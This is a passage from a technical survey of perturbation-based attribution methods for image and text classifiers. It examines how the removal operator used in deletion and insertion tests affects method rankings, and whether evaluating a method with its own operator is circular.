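| Symmetric | Mean colour | 0 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 43.5 |
| Symmetric | Training patch | 65.2 | 0 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| Symmetric | Histogram | 6.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 35.8 |
| Symmetric | cv2 | 70.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 0 |
| Most relevant first | Mean colour | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
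| Most relevant first | Training patch | 10.2 | 0 | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Most relevant first | Histogram | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Most relevant first | cv2 | 11.1 | −0.7 | 10.5 | 0 |

Blücher and colleagues conclude that matching gives the best results, and this holds in six of the table's eight rows. In the other two, Shapley values computed with training patches are ahead by 0.0015 and 0.0007. Differences this small are best treated as ties, especially since the table has no error bars.

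Averaged over all twelve mismatched pairs, a mismatch worsens the symmetric score by about 0.040 but the deletion score by only 0.008. The rest of the loss in the symmetric score comes from least-relevant-first removal. For these Shapley values, deletion curves alone would hardly show whether the operators matched.

The loss also depends on which operators are involved. Mean colour and histogram both fill a region with one flat colour, and swapping one for the other lowers the symmetric score by at most 0.011. Swapping mean colour and cv2 lowers it by 0.044 in one direction and 0.070 in the other. Shapley values computed with training patches lose almost nothing when the test uses mean colour, but values computed with mean colour lose 0.065 when the test uses training patches. The linear model gives no reason to expect this asymmetry.

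### What the method removes can matter more than what replaces it

The advantage of matching operators looks small next to the differences between attribution methods. With cv2 as the test's removal operator, matched Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched ones, computed with mean colour, scored 0.40. Both did better than matched occlusion, in a version called PredDiff, which scored 0.33, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scored 0.35. LRP removes nothing and instead passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

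Another matched method, ArchAttribute, starts from an image with every region removed, restores one region at a time and records the effect. It scored 0.25. All three matched methods filled the gaps with cv2, so the fill cannot explain why their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.47. Occlusion removes one region at a time from an otherwise complete image. Shapley values average each region's effect over the cases used by occlusion and ArchAttribute and everything between them, and most of a deletion curve also lies between those two cases. In this experiment, the choice of which sets of regions to remove mattered more than the choice of what to replace them with.

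Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values beat the best alternative. That is true of the cv2 test, but less clear when the test uses diffusion inpainting, which took too much computation to use for the Shapley values themselves. They scored this test by how far the average for the most-relevant-first order fell below the average for a random order. Shapley values with training patches scored 0.22, LRP 0.21, Shapley values with mean colour 0.20 and occlusion with training patches 0.18. The poor choice of mean colour as the operator was enough to put Shapley values slightly behind LRP, which needs a single backward pass through the network. These figures come from the January 2024 preprint of the study, which was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year.

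Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, kept the removal operator nearly constant and varied the sets of regions removed. Their attribution methods faded regions toward the average colour of ImageNet, and their evaluation filled pixels with the average colour of the image. They used three classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into about 49 regions. The score was again the symmetric one, in percent. Removing one region at a time scored 13.3%, and removing all regions but one scored 14.9%. Using several thousand random sets, each containing about half the regions, scored between 24.0% and 25.8%, depending on how the method turned the outputs into attributions.

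Random sets also required far more runs of the classifier, so the improvement could have come from the extra computation. A comparison by Pihlgren and Främling helps to rule this out. One of their sampling schemes starts with sets that remove as few or as many regions as possible and only slowly moves toward sets that remove about half. With 400 runs for each photograph, this scheme scored between 9.0% and 17.3%, while random sets scored between 22.3% and 24.1%. With several thousand runs, the first scheme still scored only between 14.7% and 18.8%.

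With only 50 runs, random sets scored 16.0% when the method averaged the outputs, but 6.8% when it used LIME or estimated Shapley values, both of which fit a linear model with about as many unknowns as there were runs. Sets of many regions therefore help only if there are enough sets for the calculation.

Every method in the text experiments removed one word at a time, so the methods differed only in their removal operator. The experiments did not test whether a method that removes several words at once would beat both plain deletion and input marginalization on both tests. Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa results suggest that it might, because LIME did much better than occlusion even though both deleted words outright.

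### Sharing a correction instead of an operator

A method and a test can also share a component other than the removal operator. *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) addresses the same problem that Kim and colleagues raise, that perturbed inputs no longer resemble the original data. It keeps those inputs but adds a module that estimates how close each one is to the original data, and it uses this estimate to weight the model's outputs when combining them into attributions. In RISE, for instance, a masked image that looks very unnatural can count for less in the average.

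An evaluator could use the same module to weight the steps of a deletion curve. The test would then discount unnatural inputs in the same way as the method, and the method could outperform others partly because of this match. To check for this, the evaluator would have to score the method with and without the correction on both the weighted and ordinary curves.

Some recent work varies the operator only in the test. Picard and colleagues kept more than 15 attribution methods fixed and computed their deletion scores under different operators, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Such an experiment measures how much the ranking of methods depends on the operator the evaluator chooses. It can't isolate the advantage of a shared operator, because that also requires changing the operator inside the method.

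## How rankings of methods change with the removal operator

A paper that introduces an attribution method usually compares it with older methods on a deletion test with one removal operator. Several studies have repeated this kind of test on the same methods with other operators to see whether the ranking changes.

### Eleven operators on one network

Picard and colleagues ran their comparison on the ResNet-50 with eleven operators. Five of these fill the removed pixels with a single colour: zero, the mean or median colour of the dataset, the mean colour of the photograph, or a random colour. Two replace the pixels with uniform or Gaussian noise. Two shuffle the pixels, either locally or across the whole photograph, and two scramble the photograph's frequency components.

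On the ResNet, the deletion ranking changed a lot from one operator to the next, while the insertion ranking changed much less. On a vision transformer, with nine operators, the deletion ranking was just as unstable as on the ResNet, and the insertion ranking was less stable. Picard and colleagues suspect that the transformer's architecture and training augmentation explain the difference.

The paper plots the ranks but gives no rank correlations, error bars or significance tests, so a large reversal is hard to distinguish from a swap between two methods with similar scores. The sample size is also unclear. More than 15 methods applied to more than 2,000 images should produce over 30,000 heat maps, but the paper reports 14,000 for this network. Either some methods were applied to fewer images or the count covers fewer methods.

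The derivation for linear models explains only some of these changes. In the experiment, the noise replaces each pixel instead of being added to it, so on a linear model, zero-mean Gaussian noise would give the same best removal order as replacing pixels with zero. If those two operators rank methods differently on a ResNet, the cause must be how the network responds to noise and to flat colour.

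### Why insertion rankings look stable

To explain the difference between insertion and deletion, Picard and colleagues measured how far each intermediate image was from the training data, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it.

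The shapes of the curves help to explain this. When a heat map is good, the deletion curve falls within a few steps, so most of its area comes from images that are still nearly complete. The insertion curve starts from an image that is all filler, rises, and then stays high, so its area is spread over many partly filled images.

Picard and colleagues argue that every insertion test starts by giving the network an unfamiliar image and rewards the heat map that makes the image familiar again in the fewest steps. If so, the ranking is stable across removal operators because they all create this same artificial task, and its stability is not evidence that the top-ranked methods have found what the network used.

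This is plausible, but the 80% figure does not establish it. The figure describes where the area under the curves lies, whereas a ranking depends on the differences between curves. Two methods could have nearly identical curves over the unfamiliar images and differ only near the end. A more direct check would be to recompute the insertion ranking from the familiar images alone and see whether it changes.

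### Forty versions of the test

Blücher and colleagues combined five operators (mean colour, training patches, histogram, cv2 and diffusion inpainting) with four ways of dividing the photograph (into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions) and the two ResNet-50 classifiers described earlier, giving 40 set-ups. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they ranked LRP, gradient times input, saliency and integrated gradients, and also included a random order. They used saliency and integrated gradients both with and without averaging over noisy copies of the input.

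The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings under most-relevant-first removal and 23 under least-relevant-first removal. These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two rankings count as different even if only the two worst methods have swapped places. But some changes were at the top of the ranking, as the table shows for three of the methods.

| Place | Training patches, most relevant first | Training patches, least relevant first | Diffusion inpainting, most relevant first | Diffusion inpainting, least relevant first |
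|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

Under most-relevant-first removal, replacing training patches with diffusion inpainting moves integrated gradients from first place to last and moves the other two methods up one place. Changing the order of removal while keeping the training patches has the same effect.

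Blücher and colleagues explain much of the change in rankings with the curve for random removal. Let $h$ be the curve's average height, on a scale where the model's output runs from 0 to 1. The average for most-relevant-first removal can't fall below 0, so no method can beat the random order by more than $h$. The average for least-relevant-first removal can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gain there is $1-h$. If an operator damages the image so badly that $h$ is only 0.1, no method can beat the random order by more than 0.1 on the most-relevant-first test, and small chance differences can decide the ranking. The least-relevant-first test still allows a gain of up to 0.9.

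The experiment fits this account. As $h$ rose, the methods' curves moved further apart under most-relevant-first removal (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together under least-relevant-first removal (−0.92). When Blücher and colleagues sorted the set-ups by $h$, the most-relevant-first rankings agreed fully at high $h$. The least-relevant-first rankings agreed best at intermediate $h$, though less clearly. At low $h$, the random order outranked established methods on both tests, so these set-ups are a poor basis for choosing a method.

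The account also suggests which columns of the table to trust. Diffusion inpainting keeps $h$ high, which suits most-relevant-first removal, and training patches make it low, which suits least-relevant-first removal. Both combinations rank LRP first, saliency second and integrated gradients third. Two rankings of three methods agree by chance one time in six, so this agreement alone is weak evidence. But the same order appears in the comparisons with 25 regions. On the symmetric score with cv2, LRP scored 0.35, saliency 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. With diffusion inpainting, their gains over a random order were 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10, respectively.

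LRP is well ahead of integrated gradients in both comparisons, so a test that reverses their order changes the answer to a practical question. Saliency and integrated gradients are only 0.02 apart with cv2, so swapping them would matter much less.

The same reasoning may explain why Picard and colleagues found insertion more stable than deletion. Flat colours, noise and shuffled pixels probably give a low random curve, which leaves methods little room to differ in deletion and plenty in insertion. However, Blücher and colleagues found more distinct rankings under least-relevant-first removal, which is equivalent to insertion when the curves run to the end. They also tested inpainting, which leaves methods little room to differ under least-relevant-first removal. The explanation remains a guess because Picard and colleagues did not sort their operators by the random curve. They also scored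 the network's raw output before its conversion to a probability, and that output is not limited to values between 0 and 1.

### What a high random curve can hide

Blücher and colleagues treat a high random curve as a sign that the model's outputs are reliable, because it means the model can still recognize the original class. Diffusion inpainting gave the highest curves, but this may be partly because it restores some of the removed evidence.

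Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heat map highlights the snow, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The diffusion model then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The classifier still predicts "husky", so the correct heat map gets a poor deletion score.

A removal operator that fills in pixels with a diffusion model can also make different heat maps look equally good. In another of the paper's examples, one map ranks scattered random pixels highest and the other a more structured set. The diffusion model reconstructs much the same picture from the remaining pixels in each case, so the two maps would get similar scores.

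Agreement between set-ups has a similar limitation. Blücher and colleagues measured it by comparing each ranking with the most frequent one among the 40. The most frequent ranking depends on which set-ups they included and is not necessarily the most accurate.

### The operator, the regions and the model

The removal operator affected the random curve more than any other design choice that Blücher and colleagues varied. Changing the operator typically moved the curve's average height by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

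The design choices had more even effects on the rankings. Blücher and colleagues measured each choice's effect by sorting the set-ups according to that choice and correlating the order with how closely each set-up agreed with the most frequent ranking.

| Set-ups sorted by | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the random curve | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Number of regions | 0.57 | 0.53 |
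| Operator | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Model | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Sorting at random gives an average correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the choice of model explained little. The correlations for the operator are inflated, because operators have no natural order and Blücher and colleagues tried every order and kept the best one. The number of regions needed no such search, and its correlations were at least as high. Under least-relevant-first removal, it even correlated more strongly than the random curve did. A paper that reports its operator but not the size of its regions therefore omits a factor that can matter about as much.

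The effect of region size also depends on the removal operator. With mean colour, histogram colours or training patches, the model performs better when the removed regions are few and large. With inpainting, it performs better when they are many and small, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly than a large one.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, give further evidence that region size matters. They compared 14 evaluation metrics on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using nine attribution methods and three dummy maps that ignore the classifier: random values, an edge detector, and a centred Gaussian blob. For the metrics that remove pixels, they tried four replacements on a ResNet-50: black, white, random values between 0 and 1, and random values between the lowest and highest in the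 image or patch.

The study compared rankings of methods under different replacement values using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For pixel flipping, a deletion score that removes individually ranked pixels, $\tau$ was below 0.2 for some pairs of replacement values, so more than 40% of the method pairs changed order. For Selectivity, which removes square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, $\tau$ was above 0.85 for every pair of replacement values compared, so fewer than 8% of the method pairs changed order.

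One possible reason is that replacing scattered pixels with a new colour creates a fine pattern over the photograph, and the network may react differently to black specks than to white ones. Removing a whole patch destroys its content whatever the replacement colour. Stassin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two metrics may differ in other ways.

Stable rankings can still be wrong. On the ResNet-50, both pixel flipping and Selectivity gave the random map a good rank. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show a similar failure on a VGG-16. They compared a random map with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. As they masked more pixels, the network's accuracy and scores fell faster with the random map. Grad-CAM usually ranks one connected area highest, so masking that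 area leaves the rest of the photograph intact, while masking random pixels damages the whole picture at once. The faster fall is therefore a poor reason to prefer the random map, which contains no information about the network.

### Similar scores do not guarantee similar rankings

Gevaert and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about the choice of operator. They ran 14 attribution methods on 256 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18 and removed pixels in three ways, by setting them to the dataset's mean colour, blurring them, and replacing them with random values. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores from each pair of operators.

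| Test | Mean colour and blur | Mean colour and random values | Blur and random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most relevant first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

They describe the different versions of a test as largely redundant and recommend choosing the operator that best suits the data instead of repeating the test with many operators.

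These correlations don't measure whether the methods keep their ranks. Gevaert and colleagues correlated each method's scores across the photographs, then averaged over the methods. A high value means that a photograph with a high score under one operator tends to have a high score under the other. Suppose that switching from mean colour to blur adds 0.1 to every deletion score of one method and leaves another method's scores unchanged. The correlation is 1 for both methods, but the switch can reverse their ranking.

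The lower correlations for insertion do not necessarily contradict Picard and colleagues' finding that insertion is the more stable test, because the two results measure different things. Gevaert and colleagues also stop the test early. If insertion stops after 15% of the pixels, at least 85% of every image it uses is filler, so it makes sense that the choice of filler affects the scores.

### Reversals and near-ties

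Comparing two methods' average scores under each operator is not enough to show that changing the operator reverses their ranking. For each photograph, the evaluator can subtract one method's score from the other's, then test whether the typical difference is clearly positive under one operator and clearly negative under the other. If either typical difference could be zero, the methods may simply have similar scores.

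Picard and colleagues do not report such a test, and neither do Blücher and colleagues, whose rankings are based on 100 photographs. Stassin and colleagues report significance levels, corrected for the number of comparisons, but these test only whether two rankings are related. Significantly related rankings can still disagree about the best method. On the VGG-16, all the methods had very close average ranks, so a change in their order means little.

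The closest test comes from Gevaert and colleagues, who compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP on every version of every metric, including the versions with different removal operators. DeepLIFT traces the difference between an input and a reference input back through the network. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several references, which takes more computation. Where the difference between the methods was significant, they reported the share of images on which DeepSHAP did better. On ImageNet, this share was between 60% and 80% for most metrics. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images for almost all metrics.

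Changing the dataset reversed the result for this pair of methods more consistently than changing the operator did. One pair can't represent all 14 methods, especially since DeepSHAP is built on DeepLIFT. An average can also hide many losses on individual images. Even on ImageNet, the better method lost on between a fifth and two fifths of the photographs under most metrics.

Gevaert and colleagues also measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods from one photograph to the next, using Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Most metrics had low values, and insertion was among the least consistent. With this much variation, a different sample of 100 photographs could reorder methods with similar averages even if the operator stayed the same. Some of the 17 and 23 rankings may therefore come from small differences that a larger sample would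 resolve. Sampling is less likely to explain the pattern that appears when Blücher and colleagues sort their set-ups by the random curve, because chance alone would not make the rankings agree more at one end.

### Choosing a test to favour a method

If several acceptable operators rank methods differently, an evaluator can choose the one that gives the desired result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) treats this choice as an attack on the evaluation. Its example compares three methods on MNIST and changes only what replaces the removed pixels. Lower scores are better.

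| Method | Score with uniform noise | Place | Score with blur | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 3 | 19.31 | 1 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 1 | 22.96 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 2 | 24.87 | 3 |

When the removal operator changes from noise to blur, LRP moves up two places and the other methods each drop one. Saliency leads LRP by 4.96 with noise but trails it by 3.65 with blur. Both gaps are much larger than the 1.25 between LRP and KernelSHAP with noise, although the comparison has no error bars.

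Wickstrøm and colleagues describe two ways to search for a favourable test. In the simpler one, which they call intra-manipulation, the evaluator looks through a set of acceptable settings for the one that gives a chosen method its best score. The set contains settings that other researchers already use, so the final choice looks ordinary. The other, inter-manipulation, also tries to make the competitors look worse. If $F_m(a)$ is the score of method $m$ with setting $a$, and higher is better, the evaluator chooses the setting that maximizes

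$$F_m(a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F_{m'}(a)$$

In the MNIST example, lower scores are better, so they take a minus sign in the formula. An evaluator promoting LRP would get $-25.19 + 20.23 + 23.94 = 18.98$ for noise and $-19.31 + 22.96 + 24.87 = 28.52$ for blur, and would publish the test with blur. Someone promoting saliency would get 28.90 for noise and 21.22 for blur, and would publish the test with noise.

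Maximizing the formula doesn't always find the setting that gives the chosen method its best rank. With three methods, a setting that lowers every score by one point lowers the chosen method's score by one and its competitors' combined score by two. Because the formula subtracts the combined score, the total rises by one although the ranking stays the same. The effect grows with the number of competitors. Subtracting the competitors' average score instead of their sum would avoid this problem, and an evaluator who cares only about first place could optimize the rank directly.

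A search can also cover settings other than the operator, and each one multiplies the number of possible tests. Wickstrøm and colleagues list the number of pixels removed at each step, how the attributions are normalized, and how the curve is turned into a single score, such as its area or a correlation with the attributions. They report large changes in the results on several datasets, with several methods and models.

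KernelSHAP doesn't come first with either noise or blur, so an evaluator who wanted it to win would need another setting. The data also limit which operators are usable. On MNIST, for instance, painting pixels black leaves the black background unchanged, so if a heat map ranks background pixels highest, removing them might cause no drop.

This can happen without the evaluator intending it. A researcher who adopts the operator from an earlier paper also gets only one of many possible rankings, and readers can't tell from that ranking whether another common operator would have reversed it. When a new method comes with its own operator, as input marginalization did, that operator is a natural choice for the test, so the evaluator doesn't need to search for a favourable setting.

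## Whether a matched test is circular or merely consistent

When researchers test a method with its own removal operator, a critic can object that the test is circular. The argument runs as follows:

1. A deletion score with the operator $R$ measures how the model's output changes under $R$.
2. The attribution method ranks features by how the output changes under $R$.
3. The ranking should therefore do well on the test, whether or not $R$ represents the absence of a feature well.
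4. So a good score is no independent evidence that the attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

A defender of the matched test can reply that it is merely consistent, because "removing a feature" has no meaning until someone picks an operator, and it makes sense to use the same one for both the attribution and its evaluation.

### One attribution method as the standard for another

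Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that tests for text classifiers are circular. Their "Logic Trap 2" is using one attribution method as the ground truth for another. A deletion test scores a set of words by how much the output drops when those words are deleted. If the set contains a single word, that score is the word's occlusion attribution. They argue that such a test "measures the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness".

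Their experiment used a BERT-base classifier with 86.4% accuracy on SST-2 and three attribution methods. Pham and colleagues had compared two of them, occlusion by plain deletion and input marginalization. The third, HEDGE, splits a sentence into ever smaller spans. It scores a span by replacing all the other words with padding tokens and measuring how far the prediction is from the boundary between the classes. The tests changed 20% of the words in each sentence. In the table, "drop" is the average fall in the output (higher is better), and "area" is the area under the deletion curve (lower is better). In the last two columns, higher is better.

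| Method | Top words deleted, drop | Top words deleted, area | Top words replaced by BERT, drop | Top words replaced by BERT, area | Low-ranked words padded, "drop" | Low-ranked words padded, "area" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** | **0.984** |

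Occlusion does best when the test deletes words, and input marginalization does best when BERT replaces them. HEDGE came last on all four of these measures, so Ju and colleagues designed a test to suit it, and it came first. That test changes two things at once, because it uses padding tokens and also removes the low-ranked words instead of the top ones. HEDGE's win therefore doesn't show what a change of operator alone can do. (The paper still calls the first of these scores a drop, but high values can be good only if the figures give the output that remains.)

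Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare attribution methods, because nobody can establish which way of changing the words is faithful. The experiment shows that which method wins depends on the operator. This doesn't settle whether their conclusion is right, since someone who thinks matched tests are merely consistent would expect the same result.

They also reject human judgement as a substitute. They trained a BERT-base model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they blanked out the questions, the model kept its answer in 64.0% of cases. A person would need the question, so a faithful attribution for this model could look wrong to a human annotator.

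### How far each premise holds

The first premise is true by definition. The phrase "attribution method as ground truth" makes it sound worse than it is, because the outputs on altered inputs are reproducible facts about the model. The dispute is over whether those outputs measure importance.

The second premise covers only methods that use $R$. It describes occlusion exactly but fits Shapley values and LIME more loosely, since they combine the results of many different removals. It doesn't apply to LRP, which removes nothing.

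The third premise is the weakest, because a test can remove sets of features that the method never removed. Zhou and Shah's results for the RoBERTa sentiment classifier show this. Occlusion and all four measures below delete words in the same way.

| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | Integrated gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with single-word drops (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.369 | 0.004 |
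| Class changes when the top word goes (higher is better) | 26.4% | 25.5% | 16.9% | 3.4% |
| Share of words deleted before the class changes (lower is better) | 40.6% | 28.1% | 39.6% | 72.3% |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.509 | 0.682 | 0.525 | 0.218 |

Occlusion necessarily leads on the two measures that delete one word. On the two that delete several, it falls well behind LIME and slightly behind integrated gradients, which doesn't delete words.

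Sharing an operator doesn't guarantee a good score, so a good matched score can provide some information. If occlusion does well on a deletion curve, then for this model the effects of removing single words are a fair guide to the effects of removing several. That is a finding about the model's behaviour under $R$. The circularity argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a good matched score is no evidence that $R$ represents absence well. The score can still be evidence that the ranking summarizes the model's outputs under $R$.

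### Attributions relative to a reference

The best argument for matching is based on the fact that an attribution is a comparison, as the linear example with two references showed. Suppose a bank explains a loan applicant's score by comparing the applicant with the average applicant, then runs a deletion test that replaces deleted features with the values of a typical approved applicant. A poor result would not be evidence against the attribution, because the attribution didn't compare the applicant with approved applicants.

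Han and colleagues give this reply a mathematical form. They define an explanation of the model $f$ at the input $x_0$ as the simple model $g^*$ that best imitates $f$ on perturbed versions of $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, usually linear, and $\xi$ is a random perturbation drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, called the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree, and its average must be zero exactly when the two agree on every perturbed input. Eight common methods fit this definition with different choices of $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. Occlusion removes one random feature at a time, LIME and KernelSHAP remove random sets with different weights, SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise, and integrated gradients multiplies the whole input by a random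 number between 0 and 1. On this view, the neighbourhood is part of an explanation's definition, and there is no best explanation until a neighbourhood has been chosen.

Stated exactly, their "no free lunch" theorem uses the distance between $f$ and the simple models, which is the worst error that even the best simple model makes on some input in the input space $\mathcal{X}$:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

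Take any explanation $g^*$ whose error on a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_1$ never exceeds $\epsilon$, so that $\max_{\xi_1} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi_1) \le \epsilon$. The theorem states that there is always another neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_2$ with

$$\max_{\xi_2} \ell(f, g^*, x_0, \xi_2) \ge d(f, \mathcal{G})$$

To prove this, we take the input on which $g^*$ is most wrong. Its error there is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because no simple model has a smaller worst error. We then let $\mathcal{Z}_2$ be the straight line from $x_0$ to that input.

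This result is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees that some bad neighbourhood exists, but evaluators may never use that neighbourhood when they blur pixels or paint them grey. It also bounds the largest error in $\mathcal{Z}_2$, which may occur at a single point, whereas the definition of an explanation minimizes the average. It concerns how closely $g^*$ reproduces the model's outputs, while a deletion score depends only on the order of the features. So the theorem doesn't establish that any particular mismatched test is unfair.

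A designer who dismisses a test with grey pixels because the method used black ones has to describe the heat map as showing importance relative to black pixels. Papers and users usually make a broader claim, for instance that the classifier relied on the dog's face. That claim doesn't specify a reference value, and most people would expect it to hold whether the removed pixels are replaced with black or grey. If the designer makes the broader claim, a test with another reasonable operator is fair, and a matched score isn't enough to support the claim.

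### A metric for every method

Zhou and Shah make the worry about circularity more general. Any attribution method $d$ can be turned into an evaluation metric by measuring how close an explanation $e$ comes to the one that $d$ produces:

$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert$$

Any explanation method $d$ defines a metric, the negative distance between an explanation and the one $d$ produces. On that metric, $d$ gets the highest possible value, zero, even if it is a useless method that always highlights the top left corner of the picture. Conversely, every metric defines a method, which is to search for the explanation that scores best. Zhou and Shah call this the definition-evaluation duality. They think that researchers treat gradients as a method and comprehensiveness as a metric largely by convention, and that occlusion already serves as both.

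They contrast this with testing a classifier, whose accuracy depends on labels withheld from it. A deletion score depends only on the model and the input. The attribution method has both, so it could compute the score itself.

Zhou and Shah start from much the same observation as Ju and colleagues but draw a nearly opposite lesson. Ju and colleagues want researchers to stop ranking methods this way. Zhou and Shah reply, in effect, that anyone who accepts the metric as a measure of quality should use whatever explanation scores best on it. In both cases we need a separate reason to think the metric measures something worth knowing, because coming first on some metric is easy. But a deletion score is less arbitrary than closeness to a map of the top left corner, because it at least depends on what the model does.

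### Black birds, unchanged inputs and pasted cats

A toy classifier scores a photograph for "crow" by subtracting the brightness of the bird from the brightness of the background, with black as 0 and white as 1. A photograph of a black crow on white snow scores 1. If removing a region means painting it black, the bird contributes 0 to that score and the background contributes 1. Painting the region white instead reverses these values, and painting it mid-grey makes each contribution 0.5.

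In matched deletion tests, the black-reference and white-reference maps both get outputs of 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. If we swap the tests, both maps score 0.67, the worst possible. The classifier responds to contrast, which involves both regions, so the defender is right that both maps are accurate. But two perfect scores don't help us choose which map to show, as the critic points out. A heat map that leaves the crow blank would mislead anyone who didn't know that "removed" meant "black".

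The opposite extreme is an operator that never changes the model's output. Occlusion and Shapley values are then zero for every feature, the deletion curve is flat, and every order gets the same score, so sharing the operator brings no advantage. If the output is always 0.9, the deletion and insertion scores are both 0.9, which is very poor for deletion and excellent for insertion. This is one more reason to compare every score with that of a random order. Han and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary operator behaves like this. Let $f(x) = \sum_i \sin(w_i x_i)$, where every $w_i x_i$ is a whole multiple of $\pi$. (The paper writes this condition as an inequality, but the argument needs exact multiples.) The output is 0 and stays 0 whichever features we set to zero, even though a slight change to any feature with a nonzero weight would move it. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP with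 a zero reference don't detect this sensitivity, and neither does a deletion test with the same reference.

The circularity charge is strongest against an operator that replaces removed regions with content from another class. Suppose an operator fills the gaps in a photograph of a dog with the corresponding pieces of a photograph of a cat, and that the effects on the classifier's score for "dog" add up. Covering the dog's head lowers the score by 0.35, of which 0.30 comes from the lost evidence and 0.05 from the piece of carpet that replaces it. Covering a patch of grass lowers the score by 0.45, of which only 0.05 comes from the lost evidence and 0.40 from the cat's face that replaces it. Occlusion therefore ranks the grass above the head, and a matched deletion test favors that ranking. A defender can correctly say that the map shows which region would lower the score most if we replaced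 it with the corresponding piece of this cat photograph, but hardly anyone would want to know that. Averaging over many photographs would make such accidents less important.

Inpainting can add evidence for the right class. Picard and colleagues note that if a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow, a generative model would also paint snow over the dog, adding more of the evidence the classifier uses. Occlusion with this operator would therefore score the snow near zero and the dog below zero. A matched deletion test would support that ranking, even though the classifier relies on the snow.

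### Three uses of a matched score

Whether these problems matter depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A matched test is right for checking that a method has computed what it defines. Han and colleagues compare fitting an explanation to training a model, and recommend setting aside some perturbed inputs for testing, which to their knowledge implementations of LIME don't do. A matched test on fresh removals serves much the same purpose. If the score is poor, the likely causes are a bug, too few samples, or interactions that one number per feature can't express. Testing with a different operator would only add another possible cause. For occlusion and the single-word metrics, where success is guaranteed, the check tests only the software.

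A matched score is useful for comparing different kinds of method if every method can use the same removal operator as the test. Blücher and colleagues' inpainting test of Shapley values, occlusion and ArchAttribute met this condition, so its scores show which of the three best summarizes the model's behaviour under inpainting.

Han and colleagues place LRP outside their framework, along with Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, so there is no neighbourhood for which LRP is the best explanation by definition. If a matched method beats LRP, the shared operator may be the reason. A win for LRP is more informative because it comes despite a likely handicap, and LRP did narrowly beat occlusion on that inpainting test.

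A matched score does not help choose the operator. Black and white score the same on the crow photograph. On a real network the scores would differ, but picking the operator with the lowest deletion score would favour whatever does the most damage wherever it is applied, and picking the one with the highest insertion score could favour an operator that changes nothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such metrics, calls the reference input an important parameter of the metric. It has to be chosen on grounds other than the metric's own results.

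Picard and colleagues propose two criteria that don't involve attribution methods: how far the model's raw class scores shrink as the operator replaces more of the image, and how close the altered images stay to the training data. Among the existing operators they measured, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. The criteria can rule out an operator that does poorly on both, but the evaluator still has to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

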